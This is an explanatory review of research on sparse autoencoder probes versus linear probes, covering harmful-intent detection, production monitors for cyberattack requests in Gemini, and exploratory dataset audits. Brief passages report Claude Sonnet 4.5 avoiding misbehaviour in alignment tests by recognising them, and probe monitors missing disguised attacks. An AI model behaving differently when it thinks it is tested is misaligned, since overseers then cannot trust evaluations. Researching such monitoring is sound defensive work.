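The drop of 0.048 means that the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction put about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, compared with about one in a thousand for the linear probe. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction had lost almost nothing that mattered for this task. The difference may have arisen because the SAE preserved cues specific to the training sources better than information that carries over to other prompts, or because it reconstructed the unfamiliar prompts less accurately in general.

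### Finetuning the SAEs on chat data

The team worried that its test was unfair to SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on that model's activations, but only on ordinary web text formatted to look like user prompts. The training data included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might lack latents for concepts that mainly come up in conversations.

The team therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on only chat data and, separately, finetuned existing SAEs on the same data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, closing roughly half the gap to the linear probe. In some cases, the best single latent in a finetuned SAE came close to the linear probe even out of distribution. But finetuning recovered only about a fifth of the AUROC lost in the reconstruction. It may have helped mainly by concentrating information about harmful intent in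 fewer latents, and less by preserving information that the original SAE had discarded.

The team tried several variations on the finetuning, and none made a clear difference to the probes. It started from SAEs for either the base model or the chat model, began finetuning before the original training had finished, and added the probing prompts to the finetuning data. It also reset some of the latents to random values, in case the existing ones were all in use and could not adapt to chat. Resetting latents tended to lower the automated interpretability scores, though these SAEs still beat the originals at probing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the short finetuning run left the new latents less well trained than the ones they replaced.

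The team recommended briefly finetuning an SAE on chat data after training it on pretraining data, since nothing more elaborate worked better. Google DeepMind later trained the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 in much the same way. Smith and colleagues caution that their setup was noisy, so a larger set of prompts might reveal differences between the variants.

### Why it might have failed

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The simplest is that harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts. Even if a perfect SAE had one latent for each concept the model uses, a sparse probe would use too few of them to detect harmful intent. A linear probe could still succeed by adding up small contributions from hundreds of features. The team could not decide whether this would be a basic flaw in SAEs, since people want to detect concepts like harmful intent, or just a sign that the concept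 is vague and depends on whoever writes the labels. But if the labels were that arbitrary, it would be surprising for a linear probe to transfer so well between datasets.

The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly. Some concepts may have had no latent, and others may have had latents that missed some cases because of absorption. A linear probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests a fault of this kind. If the SAE were perfect, the probe would do equally well on both, even if harmful intent were a complicated concept.

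Spurious cues can have latents too, and of the possible explanations, this one most weakens the original argument. A latent for question marks is simple and interpretable, and a sparse probe will use it if it separates the training examples. Limiting the number of latents makes the probe simpler but no more likely to use the right ones. Someone could fix this by inspecting the chosen latents and removing the suspicious ones, but the team had already removed such cues from the data. The team guesses that several of these problems occur together. Better training could fix missing or blurred latents, but it would not help much if useful concepts are not simple combinations of the model's features.

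Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not make sparse probes transfer better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. In his view, that idea already had only weak support, so its failure revealed little about SAEs in particular. He considered it fairer to have a person choose which latents the classifier may use, because the classifier then benefits from the latents being interpretable.

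Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about. He would have accepted a probe that performed nearly as well as the linear one, but he took such a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right about the sparse probes, but it does not apply to the reconstruction results, where the number of latents was not limited. Marks also accepts that poor reconstruction is a problem with SAEs specifically.

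A reader of the post raised a related problem with the labels. The model might use a concept that overlaps with people's idea of harmful intent but differs slightly. An SAE that found the model's concept would be more faithful to the model but score worse against human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would better test whether SAEs find the concepts the model uses, but someone who needs to catch harmful requests needs a detector that follows the human definition.

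### What one saturated test can establish

The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so SAE probes could at best have tied. A harder task might have given a sparse probe room to show an advantage. But sparse probes were also expected to lose less performance than linear ones when the data changed, and they lost more, which the linear probe's near-perfect score doesn't explain.

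The data cleaning matters more. The team noticed the question-mark cue by inspecting the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench, and it found other cues, such as prompts that ended in brackets. It then standardised the formatting before training any of the final probes. An SAE had therefore helped to remove cues that the linear probe might have wrongly relied on. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison somewhat against SAEs, although they think they could have found the cues in other ways given more time. A fair test of the whole workflow would give two teams the raw data, one with an SAE and the other with simpler tools, and compare their finished monitors.

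The test also covered only one concept, at one layer of one model, and results on other tasks have differed. An Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken found that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse when the team took each latent's maximum over the prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that SAE probes built this way did better. Smith and colleagues got little benefit from taking the maximum, perhaps because the evidence in their task was concentrated at the end of the prompt. When the evidence is spread across many tokens, how a probe combines them may matter as much as whether it uses an SAE.

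### The decision

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs as a method. The team would still use SAEs as one tool among others. It did not claim that SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It also expected the same limits to apply to related methods such as transcoders and crosscoders.

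The harmful-intent result alone would not have changed Nanda's mind. He told Marks that several findings together had done so, and Smith and colleagues list much the same evidence. SAEs had done poorly in AxBench's steering tests and in Farrell and colleagues' attempt at unlearning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they rarely beat ordinary classifiers across 113 datasets. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

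Researchers also kept finding faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing features and latents that fail to fire when they should. The clear successes were mostly on narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. The team thought that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward, though none of this proved that SAEs could not work.

This is a reasonable basis for deciding what a research team should do next, which requires less certainty than deciding whether SAEs work. The negative results came from different tasks and mostly from different groups, so a flaw in the harmful-intent test would not overturn them all. They do share a bias, because nearly all of them involved a concept that somebody already knew and could label examples of, and supervised methods should do best under those conditions. Marks argued that when an ordinary classifier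 beats an SAE, the result should often lower people's hopes for interpretability in general, since they learn nothing about how the model works from a linear probe used only as a classifier.

The team recommended that people who continued with SAEs put less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and instead pick a known fault, work out its cause, and check that a new design fixes it. It cited Matryoshka SAEs as a successful example. It also saw value in training SAEs with much less compute, even if quality fell somewhat, and in using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable problem or if somebody made real progress on the core faults. Meanwhile, it planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and what changes between versions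 of a model.

### From understanding everything to useful tasks

Later in 2025 the team extended this change of direction beyond SAEs. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that the most ambitious version of interpretability Nanda had once hoped for was "probably dead". In late November, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems. It now measured progress with "proxy tasks", tasks on current models chosen to track a larger goal.

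*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses SAEs as its main example of what had gone wrong in the team's earlier work. The team writes that it made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by judging SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction error. It had found designs with lower error, but it could not say how low the error needed to be or what a given improvement would make possible. It learned far more from trying to use SAEs on tasks. The team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but it recommends labelled data and simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

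*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the same argument with work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests, but partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. According to the Google DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although one hope for SAEs had been that they would supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts. The team notes that the vector might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so have caused some of the increase, but doesn't think this happened.

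Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that great scientific advances mostly come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. The team concedes that basic research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that interpretability researchers already do plenty. It is still interested in SAE research with a clear goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but it does not consider lower reconstruction error such a goal.

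A result from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, fits the team's original prediction. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that look for personal information in text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire found that SAE probes carried over from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did, which is the kind of transfer that failed for harmful intent. Goodfire has an interest in the method, but the task was a practical one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges the detection of personal information as a counterexample, but notes that the SAE does worse there when the data is only in English. SAEs may therefore help with some changes in the data, such as a change of language, and not with others.

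### Probes in production

Smith and colleagues had expected that linear probes could already monitor deployed models with little compute. Google DeepMind also set up an applied interpretability subteam to use models' internals to make them safer in production. Its later work shows that the near-perfect score of 2025 had made the problem look easier than it was.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Such requests are difficult to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, because training on very long prompts was 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly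 of harmless code, on jailbreaks, and on conversations that gradually turn malicious.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99% | 70% | 63% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 3.5% |
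| Attention probe, rolling windows | 3% | 2% | 26% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6% | 9% | 14% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the attack. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest moving average solves this, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless passage will score high. The probe that used this method also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

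An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. The version Kramár and colleagues selected does this within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. With $\alpha_j$ for the weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ for its score, the basic calculation is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

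A short attack can therefore stand out in a long prompt, but one odd token is less likely to set off the alarm.

AUROC greatly understates how much false alarms matter in production. A probe can rank nearly every pair of harmful and harmless prompts correctly and still have no threshold that works well enough at that scale. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and a monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore count false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks in their weighted error.

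The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, because it uses activations the model has already computed. When the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error is lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google put into its public Gemini products. However, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim that probes protect much against attackers who adapt to them.

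The main comparison in the production work included no SAE probes, so it does not show whether an SAE would have helped. The improvements came from better ways of combining tokens, and the selected probe is less interpretable than the linear probe that beat the SAEs in 2025.

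## Comparing SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on many datasets

The harmful-intent test and Goodfire's work on personal information each covered a single concept, so neither shows how often SAE probes beat ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a piece of code is in Python. The researchers deliberately included hard ones too, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

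The researchers did not expect SAE probes to outperform ordinary classifiers when clean data was plentiful. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it cannot add information, and it loses some. But it might help when data is scarce or mislabeled. If one latent already represents the concept, a probe needs few examples to find it and is less likely to fit mistakes in the labels.

### The probes and their rivals

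Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text and ran it through the SAE's encoder. They ranked the latents in much the same way as in the harmful-intent test and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They used SAEs of three widths, from 16,000 to 1 million latents. Width made little difference in a preliminary run, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes.

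The ordinary classifiers took the raw activation at the same token as input. The five kinds were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers tried ten settings of each. Plain logistic regression most often performed best.

They chose layer 20 because the ordinary classifiers did best there, which could disadvantage the SAE probes if the latents work better at another layer. But they chose the L0 and the number of latents using the SAE probes' test scores, and they acknowledge that this leak slightly favours the SAEs.

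### Does another method help?

With enough SAE probes to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the quiver of arrows, in which each probing method is an arrow. For every dataset, they picked the ordinary method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then added the SAE probes to the set, picked again, and took the difference:

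$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of ordinary and SAE}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of ordinary})$$

"Best" always means best on the validation data, so $\Delta$ can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone with both methods would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test than with logistic regression.

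With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The average change on those 14 was about eight times as large as the overall average, because $\Delta$ is zero on the 99 datasets where an ordinary method still scored best. Adding several SAE probes at once also gives them more chances to win validation by luck, which counts against them in the test scores. But SAE probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison with ordinary probes, so the selection procedure did not create the result.

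### Four harder conditions

The conditions in which the researchers hoped for an advantage were these:

| Condition | What varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes to the set |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Adding SAE probes to the set |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
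| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

Choosing a probe using validation data makes no sense in the last two rows, because in one the validation labels are also wrong and in the other the validation texts have not shifted. The researchers therefore chose one SAE probe in advance for each row.

SAE probes gave no average improvement with few examples or imbalanced classes, at any setting. Under some settings, they were chosen by validation score on up to 40 datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most methods get a perfect validation score with a handful of examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. With wrong labels, the SAE probe had the higher test score on many individual datasets but was no better on average. A smaller set of experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B covered every condition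 except shifted data and gave the same overall result, though a few datasets clearly favoured SAE probes.

The shifted texts included translations, texts with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters, and harder versions of two standard language tests. SAE probes often lost more performance on these texts than logistic regression did. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found this when detecting harmful intent. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task, based on written descriptions of the latents, and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but did not help on a third. The gains were small compared with the original drop, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause.

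The better explanation was that relevant latents generalized poorly. One latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours but didn't indicate that it worked mainly in English. A probe on the raw activation isn't limited to the latents and can use any direction that separates the training examples, including one that English and French happen to share.

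### How a better baseline removed most of the gain

Kantamneni and colleagues report that some of their early findings favoured SAEs until they put more work into the alternatives. The clearest example is how a probe combines tokens. The experiments described so far used only the last token, but someone checking a text for hate speech would read all of it.

An easy way to pool SAE activations over a text is to take each latent's maximum. Most latents are zero on most tokens, so the maximum shows whether a latent was active anywhere in the text. Taking the maximum makes little sense for raw activations, because their axes are arbitrary. A comparison that does so for both therefore puts raw activations at a disadvantage, even though it treats them the same way.

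The researchers instead gave the raw activations an attention probe, simpler than the one for Gemini. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$. With $a_t$ for the activation at token $t$, it computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot a_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot a_u}}$$

so that $q$ decides which tokens matter and $v$ decides what to look for in them.

SAE probes that read the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%. When the researchers added attention probes and let both sides choose between reading one token and reading them all, it fell to 8.7%. They describe a random sample of 60 datasets but publish scores for 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. So the whole rise and fall concerns a handful of datasets. The scores themselves are more informative:

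| AUROC | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum over text | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweets expressing happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Texts on digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Sentence pairs with no logical link | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |
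| Average of 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

The SAE columns use an SAE with an L0 of 408, and the last row averages the published scores. In the first three rows, most or all of the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from reading the whole text, and an attention probe that also read the whole text matched or beat it. The SAE probe's advantage on the disease texts is real. For the sentence pairs, pooling made the SAE probe much worse, probably because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate rather than on whether some concept appears in either.

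The pooled SAE probe won on nearly a fifth of the datasets, but on average it was still 0.010 below plain logistic regression on the last token. The gap between the SAE probe and the ordinary classifier is about the same whether both use one token (0.015) or the whole text (0.016). The gap is small, but it is enough to make the SAE a poor default because the SAE is the more complicated method.

The improved comparison also has a weakness, because the attention probe learned which tokens to use while the SAE probe had to take the maximum across tokens. An attention probe on the latents might have narrowed the gap. Among eight SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 2B, from plain ReLU to Matryoshka, the newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

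### Where SAE probes have won

Kantamneni and colleagues were partly trying to reproduce a 2024 Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. In that study, which they presented as preliminary, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one that people had written.

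The SAE probes' slight advantage on the synthetic sets depended on taking each latent's maximum over the prompt. On the human-written set, using only the last token worked better, and with Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the SAE latents. The raw-activation classifiers were logistic regressions on the last token or on the maximum of each coordinate. Taking the maximum gives a classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the SAE probes may have fitted quirks of the synthetic text. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might work better but did not test it.

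On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, their SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. The SAE's training mix was 90% biology text, which may have given it better latents for biology, and a broad topic may carry over between languages more easily than an exact phrase. But this is only one dataset, and the raw-activation probe got no comparable benefit from the extra biology text.

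They also trained a classifier on only the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activation. The researchers guess that shrinkage leaves a trace of every feature in the residual. Whatever the reason, a good score from the latents evidently does not show that the SAE has concentrated the relevant information in them.

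Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a weaker baseline in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested Gemma models on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. For each latent, they added up its values over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Logistic regression on these yes-or-no values often beat both a word-count method and a probe on raw activations. On multilingual toxicity, the classifiers using latents reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for those using raw activations.

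However, that probe on raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE probe used the whole text, so the comparison can't separate the value of the latents from the value of the other tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced pooled latents to yes-or-no values in the same way, their probes got worse. The evidence on transfer between languages is also less favourable than the title suggests, since classifiers trained on English lost 15 to 20% of their F1 in other languages. More surprisingly, Gallifant and colleagues could predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly using latents from the 2-billion-parameter model. These worked nearly as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better, but the baseline was again a last-token probe.

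Goodfire's test for Rakuten is the strongest evidence in favour of SAE probes, because its baselines were good. The task was to label every token as part of a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these, so pooling did not give the SAE probe an advantage. Goodfire tried several kinds of classifier on both latents and raw activations, kept the best for each, and tuned attention probes extensively. The SAE probe found more of the personal information in real messages than any other probe. It was also more robust to wrong labels, whereas the 113-dataset study had found no such advantage.

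The SAE probe was the best probe for this task, but a finetuned DeBERTa equalled it when the marked text had to match exactly and beat it when matching half the tokens was enough. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model than Llama 3.1 8B, which supplied the activations for the probe. Goodfire suggests three reasons why its result differs from earlier ones: the change from synthetic to real data may have been larger, much of the text was Japanese, and its SAE had an expansion factor of only 8, which may have reduced feature splitting. Goodfire did not isolate the effect of any of these.

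SAE probes did worse than a linear probe in Apollo Research's comparison on detecting deception. Goodfire cites this as a case in which SAE probes generalized less well to new data. A stronger baseline could only have widened the gap.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should give both classifiers the same tokens and let each combine them in a way that suits its inputs. Classifiers on raw activations need learned pooling, such as an attention probe, and SAE probes should be allowed to use it too. Goodfire tried attention probes on both kinds of input, but its simpler SAE probe, a set of decision trees applied token by token, still performed best.

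Tuning effort is harder to equalise because it includes more than the classifier's settings. Choosing among SAEs of different widths is also tuning, as is training an SAE on extra text about the subject. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed five kinds of classifier on raw activations and only logistic regression on latents, but they could also choose among several SAEs for the latents, so it isn't obvious which method gained more from tuning.

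Researchers should choose among these options using only validation data. When the test data will differ from the training data, the validation data also needs to differ from the training data, but in a different way than the test data does. For example, a researcher could choose a method by its performance on French texts and report its performance on Japanese texts.

A comparison also needs to report average differences alongside win rates and use datasets with room for improvement. Logistic regression on the last token already scored at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets in the pooling experiment, so an SAE probe could hardly have won on those. Even a comparison that met all these conditions would measure usefulness for detection. It would not answer Marks's objection that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE has decomposed activations correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues concede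 that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They propose testing this on board-game models, such as those for chess and Othello.

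## Finding what nobody has labelled: data errors, hidden behaviours and audits

The comparisons between SAE probes and ordinary classifiers all used concepts that people had already labelled. Defenders of SAEs think the method is better suited to exploration, where nobody can train a linear probe because nobody knows in advance which concept matters. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as the difference between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones.

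Most exploratory studies follow the same steps. The researcher takes two sets of texts, or one set of prompts and two models, and computes for each latent the difference in its average activity,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb E_A[f_i] - \mathbb E_B[f_i]$$

The researcher then takes the latents with the largest differences, reads the texts that activate them most, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and tests it by other means. The test is essential because some of the many latents will differ by chance, and the written descriptions of latents are often wrong.

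### Errors in datasets

In a simple example, Google DeepMind's question-mark latent exposed a difference in format between the harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed this flaw using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one that will use the data. The flaw is in the text, so someone could screen a dataset with Gemma 2 and its published SAEs before training a probe on a larger model.

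Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such flaws more systematically. For each of their 113 datasets, they found the single latent that classified best and had GPT-4o describe it. Some of these latents had no sensible connection to the task. For example, a latent for strings of numbers and mathematical notation best identified headlines from the Obama years, with an AUROC of 0.78. In other cases the description was wrong. One latent picked out Italian items with an AUROC of 0.99, but its description mentioned only the names of researchers and scientific authors.

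One of the two cases the researchers followed up was CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on some sentences labelled as grammatical, and many of these did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own mistakes.

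On the sentences with disputed labels, this one latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. But the test favours any classifier that departs from the original labels, so this result doesn't by itself show an advantage for SAEs. The original labels are wrong on these sentences by definition, while a coin toss would be right half the time. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than the other two on the sentences whose original labels were right.

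The other case was a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. The best latent for this task had an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space.

Logistic regression led to the same conclusions in both cases. It marked many of the same CoLA sentences as ungrammatical, and when the researchers ran the classifier for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This was possible because both datasets already had labels, and a classifier trained on them had learned to use the flaw even though nobody had labelled it.

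The researchers tried logistic regression only after the SAE had shown them what to look for, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether they would have found the flaws without the SAE. They still see advantages in SAEs, because Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the latents and an SAE can separate cues that a single classifier would combine into one score.

### Hypotheses about collections of text

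Social scientists often have many texts with an outcome attached, such as headlines and their clicks, and want to know which properties of the text predict the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole text. A regression with an L1 penalty then picks the 20 latents that best predict the outcome. For each latent, GPT-4o reads texts that activate it strongly and texts that activate it weakly, then proposes three descriptions. The researchers keep the description that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

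They also work out how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, with outcomes running from 0 to 1. Then

$$S_{\text{description}} \;\ge\; S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(q_{\text{description}},\,q_{\text{latent}})}$$

where the two $q$s are the share of texts that the description does not fit and the share on which the latent is inactive. Suppose headlines that activate a latent win more clicks 30 percentage points more often than the rest, both $q$s are 90%, and precision and recall are 0.9. The description must then separate the headlines by at least $0.30 - 0.1/0.9 = 0.19$. If precision and recall are only 0.7, the formula guarantees nothing.

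In the final test, which does not use the SAE, GPT-4o mini reads texts not used in training and marks which descriptions fit each one. A regression on all 20 descriptions together then shows which predict the outcome, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. Movva and colleagues also applied this test to three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam trains a small network on the outcome and has a language model describe its units, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples.

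| Significant hypotheses, out of 20 | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Congressional speeches and party | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

This is one of the best results for SAEs on any task, because the researchers used strong baselines and reported how many hypotheses failed. A quarter of the SAE's hypotheses did. When the researchers asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant. Some of the other 67 may be true but redundant, since a hypothesis that repeats another adds nothing to a joint regression.

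The SAE's lead was smaller when the answer was known. In one test, each method had to recover five topics from texts labelled by whether they belonged to any of them. Averaged over the five topics, the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic. On bills before Congress, the scores were 0.67 and 0.65. The language-model methods did far worse on both datasets.

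HypotheSAEs also found patterns that earlier research had missed. An older study of the same speeches listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 with the 33 new hypotheses. The new hypotheses are also easier to read. The older list includes "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase but doesn't show what Democrats thought of them, while the matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises the oil industry.

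A property that predicts an outcome need not cause it, and later work has focused on statistical methods. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers hold background variables fixed while they select latents, so that a difference between two parties is less likely to come from the subjects they were debating. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its concepts from an SAE trained on outside text and formally tests many of them at once.

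### Reading the output of other models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same approach to study AI models through what they write. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a Goodfire SAE with 65,536 latents, then record each latent's highest value in the text. Because the activations come from the reader, the researchers can study a model without access to its own activations.

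To find what distinguishes one model from others, the researchers compare how often each SAE latent fires on its answers and on other models' answers to the same prompts. A language model summarises the largest differences, and another checks every answer for each proposed property. Grok 4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The researchers also had a language model compare the answers directly, without the SAE. This cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

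They also looked for pairs of properties that occur together unexpectedly. For two latents $i$ and $j$, they compute

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where each $p$ is a share of the texts. The result is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. If 1% of texts are in Croatian, 2% contain many emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among them, the score is $\ln 50 / \ln 100 = 0.85$. The researchers then drop pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", which nobody would find surprising.

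A check of the SAE method used 990 ordinary texts mixed with ten that contained planted correlations, including one between Croatian and emojis. The method recovered the correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

The most complete case concerns Tulu 3, an open model finetuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt correlated with a latent for hope in the response. The language-model baseline had not found this correlation. The responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. When the researchers tested Tulu on new prompts, it also produced the sentence, mainly on problems with several parts and a character in them, and to some extent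 even on coding problems. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the sentence.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation acknowledged trade-offs in more of its answers than the last, and from GPT-4.1 on, the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. The latents also suggested that newer models increasingly personify objects in role-play. The researchers tested this on 185 new prompts and found that GPT-5 did so almost every time.

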